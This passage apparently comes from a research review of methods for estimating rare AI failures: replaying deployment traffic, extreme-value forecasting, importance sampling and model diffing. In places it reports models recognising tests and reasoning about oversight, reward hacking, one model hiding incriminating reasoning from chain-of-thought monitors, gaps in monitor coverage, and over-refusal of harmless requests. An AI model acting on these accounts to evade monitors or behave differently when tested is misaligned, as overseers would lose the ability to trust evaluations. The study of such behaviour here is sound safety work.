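| Forecasts from before GPT-5.4's release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two errors that had favoured replay. Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory. The forecasts they made entirely before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

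### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users send different messages to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4) for its actual rate of some behaviour and r(5.4→5.2) for its simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2. Then

r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)].

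The first factor on the right measures the error from the simulated environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The second measures the effect of using older conversations. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that served real users, which they have since fixed.

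Changes in what users ask also matter. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation, but the variation still suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations.

### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

Forecasting a known category of misbehaviour requires only a grader for that category. To find new kinds, Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit of the responses. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would notice any that appeared at least ten times. They asked how common each kind had to be for the total chance of missing any of them to stay below 5%.

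Each of the ten kinds can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A behaviour meets that requirement if its expected count is about 20, which is a rate of 1 in 35,000 across 700,000 conversations. The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000 for the same sample, but a single example would have to be enough to identify a new behaviour.

The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real traffic. How much we can conclude from this depends on whether the audit detects everything that appears ten times. The only direct evidence is that researchers found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, when they later audited a simulated deployment of that model. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this was an easy test.

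OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), describes a test of a different automated monitor, which reads the work of coding agents. OpenAI removed or shortened the description of each known type of misbehaviour in the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still notice examples. The monitor gave 95% of serious cases a severity of at least 2 out of 4, but fewer than half received a 3, the level at which people usually review them. The sample could therefore contain an unfamiliar failure that the monitor flags but nobody reviews.

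### Do models recognise the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Tests that look artificial also differ from deployment inputs, so good behaviour on them may not carry over. Replayed conversations lack many of the obvious signs of a test because they come from real users.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified whether each conversation came from a test. Monitors also checked GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment and, separately, for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

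| Source | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

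Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and tests for reward hacking check whether it cheats to get a good score. Replayed conversations were far closer to real use on all three measures than these tests were.

The first column shows that a model can identify tests when asked, not that it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result. The model relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

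The averages for the scheming tests also depend heavily on one dataset, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 examples. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 96% of that dataset's examples but in 0% to 78% of those in the other datasets, so how often a model shows awareness of being tested varies widely between tests.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could be used instead by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

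Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat is useful if nothing better is available, but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

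Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for the categories of misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat also contains only conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may be less useful for forecasting how another company's models behave.

### Simulating agents

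Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read and edit hundreds of files, and those files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the evaluation is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Shown a simulated record and a real one, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. A stronger judge might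 still notice a difference.

OpenAI used a version of this method before releasing GPT-5.5. The system card reports severity-3 misbehaviour in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and none of severity 4. By the rule of three, even 120,000 independent cases without a severity-4 failure would be consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 40,000. A rate that high could mean many serious failures for agents that carry out millions of tasks.

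OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags. If the flag rate were 0.01% of tasks, for example, 54,000 tasks would produce about five flags, and a fall from five to two or three could easily be due to chance.

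The same system card says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write incriminating information in it. Some of the fall in flags could therefore have happened because misbehaviour became harder to detect, although Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests.

### How later forecasts have fared

OpenAI has continued to use replay for ChatGPT. In the GPT-5.5 card, in April 2026, it called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that a simulation of GPT-5.5 typically came within a factor of 1.2 of that model's actual rates. The errors were larger for rarer behaviours, mostly by about as much as chance would produce.

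That check used conversations and outcomes from the same model, so it measured the accuracy of the simulation, not of a forecast. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much since making them.

To forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5. This comparison removes any bias that affects both simulations equally. Prohibited sexual content was the only category with a statistically significant increase, from 0.05% to 0.07%. Harmful responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

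Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the main results. The company designed the method and supplied the graders. It also holds the private data, so outsiders can't check how well the forecasts matched real use. Williams and colleagues did publish the failed hypothesis and corrections that made their own method look worse, which makes their account more credible.

### What old conversations leave out

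Williams and colleagues' sample also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A larger sample of the remaining conversations wouldn't fill these gaps. People may well use temporary chats for unusual or sensitive requests, so the missing conversations could differ from the rest.

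Old conversations also contain little evidence about how a new model will behave when it uses abilities that older models lacked. If a new model can run a small company's accounts, users will start asking it to, but few will have asked an older model that couldn't. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even deliberately oversampling risky conversations would not solve this problem if the old records don't contain inputs that bring out the new behaviour.

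Replay also covers only the next response, not how a user might react or where the conversation might then go. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but they don't rule out rare failures that develop over a long exchange.

Random samples of real use are best for measuring behaviours that appear dozens of times in the sample. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 messages would appear about 70 times in a sample of 700,000, enough to estimate its rate to within about a quarter. One that occurs once in 10 million messages would probably not appear in the sample, but a service handling 100 million messages a day would produce about ten cases daily. OpenAI therefore recommends using replay alongside red-teaming and other tests designed to find rare failures.

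## Can the rate of a failure too rare to observe be estimated?

When a sample contains no failures, the count gives an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show how far below that limit the rate is. Estimating the rate requires other information, and the kind needed depends on why no failures appeared.

An evaluator may miss a failure because they haven't tried the prompts that cause it. They then have to extrapolate from a few hundred or thousand prompts to the millions that users will send. Or they may have the right prompt, or an exact description of the inputs, but the failure is so unlikely that ordinary sampling almost never produces it. In that case, they can sample in a way that makes the failure more common, then correct the estimate for the changed sampling.

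### Extrapolating to prompts nobody has tried

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts once each without a failure. One prompt might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 10 billion, but both count as a pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these probabilities and used the highest ones to forecast what would happen with many more prompts. Their method has four steps:

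1. Draw m prompts from the deployment distribution and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −2.22 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.37 for 50%.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

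The last step gives

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)),

where pₙ is the forecast for the most dangerous of the n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution resembles one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S is close to a straight line at high scores.

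On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts each trigger the failure with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Using base-10 logs, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should fall by another third to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, and to 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then trigger the failure about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 test prompts.

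The same line also gives forecasts of the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold and of the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. That chance is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i, and it can be high even if every pᵢ is low.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each substance, and tested two versions of Claude from 2024 and their base models. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In this table, an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of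 ten.

| Forecast | Average error, top-ten fit | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. An evaluator who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the top-ten fit produced them only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

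Most of these tests counted only one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, because researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed text without sampling. However, a paraphrase would be just as useful to someone with bad intentions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers searched for a keyword in 100 to 500 sampled responses per prompt. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This test may have been easier, because only fairly likely outputs show up in so few responses.

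The method helped less with ordinary instructions a developer might give a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant. The researchers measured how often such instructions led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that would avoid a shutdown. On questions where no instruction in the test had made that answer more likely than not, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

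### What can break the forecast

The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 after release comes from a new use that the test lacked, and each of these prompts has a 1% chance of eliciting the failure. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would include about 100 of them, with a 63% chance of at least one failure. The ten highest scores in the test would not reflect this risk. Users can also shift the distribution on purpose by sharing a prompt that elicits the failure, which makes that prompt more common than one in 100,000.

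A small test can mislead even when the distribution stays the same. In the three-region example, the rarest region supplies 1% of the prompts, so a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none from it. All ten points on the line would then come from the other two regions, and if prompts in the rarest region are much more dangerous than the rest, the forecast would be too low.

The tests also covered only deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a service that handles billions a day would mean scaling up by a factor of at least a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking it would require the billions of test prompts that the method is meant to avoid.

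Measuring the elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of computation. Sampling a hundred responses to each of 10,000 prompts means generating a million responses, and a hundred per prompt is still too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure these probabilities with less computation.

### Sampling where failures are common

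Let P(x) be the probability of an input or response x in normal use, and let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is μ = Σ P(x) · f(x). Now choose a second distribution Q, called the proposal, that produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · f(x).

The right side is an average over draws from Q. The evaluator draws N samples from Q, gives each failure a weight of P(x)/Q(x), adds up the weights and divides by N. This estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

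Suppose the true rate is one in a million. A proposal produces the failure in 10% of draws, and every failure has a weight of 0.00001. With 1,000 draws, the evaluator sees about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. If r is the share of draws that fail, the relative standard error is

√((1 − r) / (r · N)) = √(0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 9.5%.

Plain sampling follows the same formula with r equal to one in a million, so it needs about 111 million draws to reach the same precision.

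### How a precise estimate can be far too low

Equal weights are an ideal case. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first part is large when the proposal rarely produces failures. The χ² in the second part is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor, and it grows as the factors become more uneven.

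An uneven proposal, which produces some kinds of failure far more readily than others, is dangerous because the evaluator may not notice the problem. Suppose the one-in-a-million failure comes in two kinds, with a rate of 0.4 per million for kind A and 0.6 per million for kind B. A proposal produces kind A in 10% of draws but never produces kind B. After 1,000 draws, the estimate is about 0.4 per million, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.33 to 0.47, far below the true rate of 1 per million. Nothing in the sample looks wrong, since the weights are equal and there are about 100 failures. More draws from this proposal would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

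The problem remains if the proposal produces kind B only rarely. If it does so once in 100,000 draws, each kind-B failure has a weight of 0.06. About 99% of runs with 1,000 draws then contain no kind-B failures and give an estimate near 0.4 per million, while the rest give about 60 per million or more. The average over many runs is correct, but an evaluator usually has only one run. A common precaution is to take a share of the draws, say 10%, from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, but if those draws are the only source of kind B, it appears about once in 17 million total draws.

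Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, show the effect in a real model. They set up two proposal methods to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces very toxic text, then reused the samples with broader definitions of "toxic". Under the original definition, both estimates were within 8% of the reference rate of 4.39 per 100,000. Under the broadest, the reference rate was 28.9 per 100,000, and the estimates were 58% and 61% too low. The proposals had learned to produce the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that the new definition included. An evaluator who changes the definition of a failure should therefore build a new proposal.

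### Rare outputs over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark that some later researchers used to test their methods. They used models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any chatbot, and inputs of random tokens from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. Each method had to estimate the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

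Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring input tokens likely to raise the target's probability. Two others extrapolated from activations, the numbers a model computes internally, without finding an input that caused the event. The better of these split each activation into two parts, assumed the parts were independent and recombined them, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did best overall, followed by recombination. The simpler extrapolation was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

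That ranking depends on how the researchers scored errors. For a true probability p and an estimate q, their penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returns zero if it finds no input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They fitted each token's adjustment using only the other tokens, but an evaluator who doesn't know the rate would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

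In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) rescored the methods with a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and can be adjusted to weigh underestimates more or less heavily. They also added a new method based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if an event requires passing six thresholds in turn, and 10% of the samples that reach each threshold pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million. Their version keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats.

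When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination did better than splitting when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer recombination for that reason, though an estimate known to be biased upward is harder to use for comparing two models.

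Every method made large errors on individual tokens, with a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. Splitting also relies on a fitted model of the activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are uncertain too, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, giving a relative standard error of 48%.

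### Near-perfect scores on school maths

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to more realistic inputs. They replaced the names and numbers in school maths problems with slots, so each template produced about 100,000 versions. Each model answered a problem several times, and the majority answer counted as its final answer.

Failures clustered on a few of the values used to fill in the problem templates. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers' method first samples every value with equal probability, then samples the values that appear in failures more often in the next round. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, plain sampling needed 156 times as many responses as this method to reach the same precision. The reduction was much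 smaller where failures were less concentrated. For a 7-billion-parameter maths model on another template, it was a factor of 3.7 with four votes per problem and 16.4 with 16 votes.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the failure rates measured in the study were mostly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The study excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures to support an estimate, so it did not test the method on the rarest failures. For the rates it did measure, the relative standard errors were about 1%, small enough to separate models that would tie on a normal benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and the maths model on 0.0614%, although both were more than 99.9% accurate.

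Kim and colleagues could check their estimates because they had already run the models on every version of each template and stored the responses. They also calculated their rates as if every name and number were equally likely, though people would use some more often than others.

### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

A chatbot can also fail on a prompt it nearly always handles well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from five models, most with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it did so at least once for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful, and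 wrongly flagging only 1 in 50,000 harmless responses would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9%.

To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sampled from a blend of each model and an altered copy that gave harmful responses more often. Blending in the original kept the importance weights moderate. Using 10 to 20 times fewer draws, they matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that 500 draws are enough for a rate of around 1 in 10,000. However, at that rate, 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one failure on average, too few to check the estimate. The comparison is more convincing at a rate of 1 in 100, where the ordinary samples contain about 100 failures.

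They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several powers of ten. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate on the requests users will actually send. To predict the risk on unseen prompts, Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with extreme value theory, which again requires assuming that the unseen prompts resemble the tested ones.

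Building their altered copies required examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to get if the behaviour almost never occurs. Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal using a related signal that they can measure on every response, even when no failure occurs. They also penalise the proposal for differing too much from the original model. The signal may cover some harmless responses, which only wastes draws. But if it misses a kind of failure, the proposal may seldom produce that kind, and the penalty can't correct this.

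Yang and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even counting the computation needed to train the proposal. On GPT-2, with 128 draws per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. That margin is wide, but small enough to distinguish a probability of one in 10 million from one in a billion.

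### Sampling without a proposal

Liu and colleagues propose weighted ensemble sampling, which draws every word from the original model. The method pauses partway through a batch of responses, groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some and drops others. Suppose there are 100 partial responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look risky. The method might continue 50 copies from the risky group and 50 from the rest. The risky copies share the group's total weight of 0.02, so each gets 0.0004. Because each group's total weight stays the same, the final estimate is correct on average however poor the grouping is.

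A poor grouping still makes the estimate less precise. On one story prompt with a reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000, random grouping was less efficient than plain sampling, while the best grouping was 2.16 times more efficient. With the best grouping, the average of 40 runs was within 4.2% of the reference, but single runs had a standard deviation of 2.00 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate. The average therefore had a standard error of about 25%, and the reference, estimated from about a million samples, had one of about 28%, so the close match was partly luck.

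Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B. For three categories with failure rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for the method they took from Angell and colleagues. But failures this common don't need a special method. Plain sampling with the same 1,024 responses would have given about the same spread as the weighted ensemble, or slightly less, in the first two categories and roughly twice the spread in the third.

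### Checking estimates against the truth

| Study | Models | Failure rates tested | Source of the reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | 1 to 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Yang and colleagues | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Separate estimates for each event |
| Liu and colleagues, stories | 33 million parameters | About 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | About 1 million responses |
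| Kim and colleagues | 7 and 20 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Mostly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Stored responses to every input |
| Angell and colleagues | Mostly 1 to 8 billion parameters | Down to about 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 responses per prompt |

Researchers have checked estimates of the rarest events only on small models, where they can run the model billions of times or the event is simple enough to calculate its probability another way. For harmful responses from larger models, they have checked estimates only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000, which plain sampling can still measure. Nobody has shown that a method that can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ on GPT-2 can also do so on a current chatbot.

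An evaluator can still test some estimates directly. In the example with two kinds of failure, 10 million ordinary draws should contain about four failures if the estimate of 0.4 per million is right, but they would contain about ten. If the estimate were right, ten or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so the evaluator would have good reason to reject it. The same check on an estimate of 0.4 per billion would take 10 billion draws. The evaluator could instead build a second proposal in a different way and compare the results, which would take fewer draws. Disagreement would show that at least one estimate is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both proposals could miss the same kind of failure.

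An evaluator can partly test a forecast across prompts in a similar way, by fitting the line to 1,000 prompts and comparing its forecast with the results on 100,000. A forecast for a billion prompts also depends on the line staying straight and on users sending the same mix of prompts. An importance-sampling estimate of one in a billion depends on the proposal distribution covering every common way of failing, and the evaluator can't tell from the failures it finds whether it has missed one.

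## How can evaluators find the inputs on which models differ?

Importance sampling starts from an already defined failure, but an evaluator can compare two models without one. Running both models on a large pool of unlabelled inputs usually costs little, while judging their outputs takes time and often expert knowledge. The evaluator can therefore set aside every input on which the models agree and judge the rest, starting with those on which they differ most.

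In the three-region example, a pool of one million real inputs would contain 16,400 disagreements. An evaluator would have to judge about 6,100 random inputs to find 100 of them, but only 100 inputs after filtering the pool for disagreements. Filtering also finds rare inputs, even if the evaluator doesn't know that the region they come from exists. Here, 4,000 of the disagreements would come from the rarest region.

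In *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), William McKeeman proposed giving the same input to several programs that should behave alike, such as compilers for one language, and investigating any input on which their outputs differ. In 2008, Wang and Simoncelli applied a similar idea to perception, with a competition between models that predict quantities such as how distorted an image looks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used the term "controversial stimuli" for images designed so that two models classify them differently. How people classify these images shows which model is closer to human vision.

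### A competition between image classifiers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, adapted the method to image classifiers and named it the maximum discrepancy competition. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr, about three times as many as in ImageNet's standard test set, and ran 11 classifiers on all of them. For each pair of classifiers, people judged only the 30 photographs on which the two answers were furthest apart. With m classifiers and k photographs per pair, the number to judge is at most

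m(m − 1)k / 2 = 11 × 10 × 30 / 2 = 1,650.

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger pool adds computing time but no work for the judges.

The researchers measured the distance between two answers using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. The distance is the length of the path between the two labels, with each step down the tree counting half as much as the step above it. By this measure, a fountain and a church are 23 times as far apart as two kinds of water bird. They also required both classifiers to give their answers a probability of at least 80%, which removed borderline cases.

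Five graduate students then checked whether each photograph showed what the first classifier had named and whether it showed what the second had named.

| Outcome | Share of judged photographs |
|---|---|
| One classifier right, the other wrong | 53.5% |
| Both right, because the photograph shows several objects | 32.9% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% |

The classifiers VGG16BN and ResNet34 had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (73.36% and 73.31%, a difference of 25 images out of 50,000), but they placed ninth and eleventh in the competition. VGG16BN also finished ahead of ResNet101, which was four percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. The ImageNet and competition rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.9. Most other classifiers kept roughly the same position, but one fell from third to seventh.

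The ranking of neighbouring models is less certain than it looks. On average, only about 16 of a pair's 30 photographs distinguish the two classifiers, and even a 12–4 split among those 16 could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Each classifier's final position is based on ten such pairs, which makes it more reliable, but differences of one or two places could still be noise. The confidence rule also affects the result, because a classifier that is overconfident when wrong has more mistakes that qualify for selection than a cautious classifier with the same accuracy.

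The search found unusual photographs. ImageNet's test images of manhole covers are all fairly plain, usually with the cover in the centre. The images the competition selected included partly hidden covers, odd colours and unusual camera angles. This comparison rests on a few examples, but we would expect this result if the classifiers had learned what an object commonly looks like and differed on its rarer appearances.

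### Requests that set two values against each other

Chatbot answers have no equivalent of the WordNet tree, so a search for disagreement needs another way to measure how far apart two answers are. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, measured this by how strongly each response favoured a particular value. They used a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations to generate more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a choice between two values. One request was about whether an internet provider should charge less in poor rural areas than in wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

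Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Graders, mostly Claude models, scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The standard deviation of the twelve scores measured how much the models disagreed. If six models score 0 and six score 6, the standard deviation is 3, the highest possible. If one model scores 0 and the other eleven score 3, it is only 0.8, so a single unusual model can go unnoticed.

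Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model differed significantly from at least nine of the other eleven. Grok 4 did so most often because it answered requests that other models treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second because it refused some harmless requests.

At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests (about 73% of the total), and on more than 70,000 (about 23%), some models favoured a value that others opposed. These percentages aren't estimates of how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every request to cause a conflict.

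For the study's main result, the researchers checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published model specification, the written rules that it trains its models to follow. Cases in which all five broke at least one rule were 5 to 13 times more common on requests with high disagreement. In some of these cases, the rules conflicted. For example, under the specification, models should assume good intentions but also restrict dangerous information. If a user asks for risky information that could have a research use, answering may break one rule and refusing may break the other.

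Disagreement can therefore lead an evaluator to a fault in the reference that no single model's responses would reveal. The ratio needs some caution, though, because it would fit an increase from 1% of requests to between 5% and 13%, in which case most high-disagreement requests would still not make all five models break a rule. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the violations depend on how one reads the rules. Sensitive subjects might also increase both disagreement and violations, even where the specification is clear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models can also diverge because of differences in training that are unrelated to the specification.

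### Describing what the differences have in common

A list of 70,000 disagreements is too long to read, and even a short list may not show what the disagreements have in common. Researchers use the term "model diffing" for methods that summarise the differences between two models, named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. The methods differ mainly in whether they search the probabilities a model assigns to text, the responses it writes, or its internal activations.

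*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches existing text for contexts in which one model predicts the next word better than another. The researchers used about 80 million words from web pages, code, books and academic papers. For each word, they combined an embedding of its context with the probabilities that the two models gave the word. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks lists of numbers into a few recurring components, then picked out groups of similar words. The researchers kept a group if the models' probabilities typically differed by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than 2.7, and had a language model label it.

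*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates short texts to which one model assigns high probability, instead of using a fixed collection of text. It measures the probability that the other model assigns to them, then repeats the process with the models swapped. Reweighting the sample so that every text within a chosen range of probability counts equally lets the method estimate how many texts receive different probabilities from the two models, and what kind of texts they are.

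Other methods need only the models' responses, so outsiders can use them on commercial chatbots. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these methods on 1,000 real prompts from WildChat. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. The other, feature-based method passes all the responses through a third model and looks for internal features that activate more often on one model's writing.

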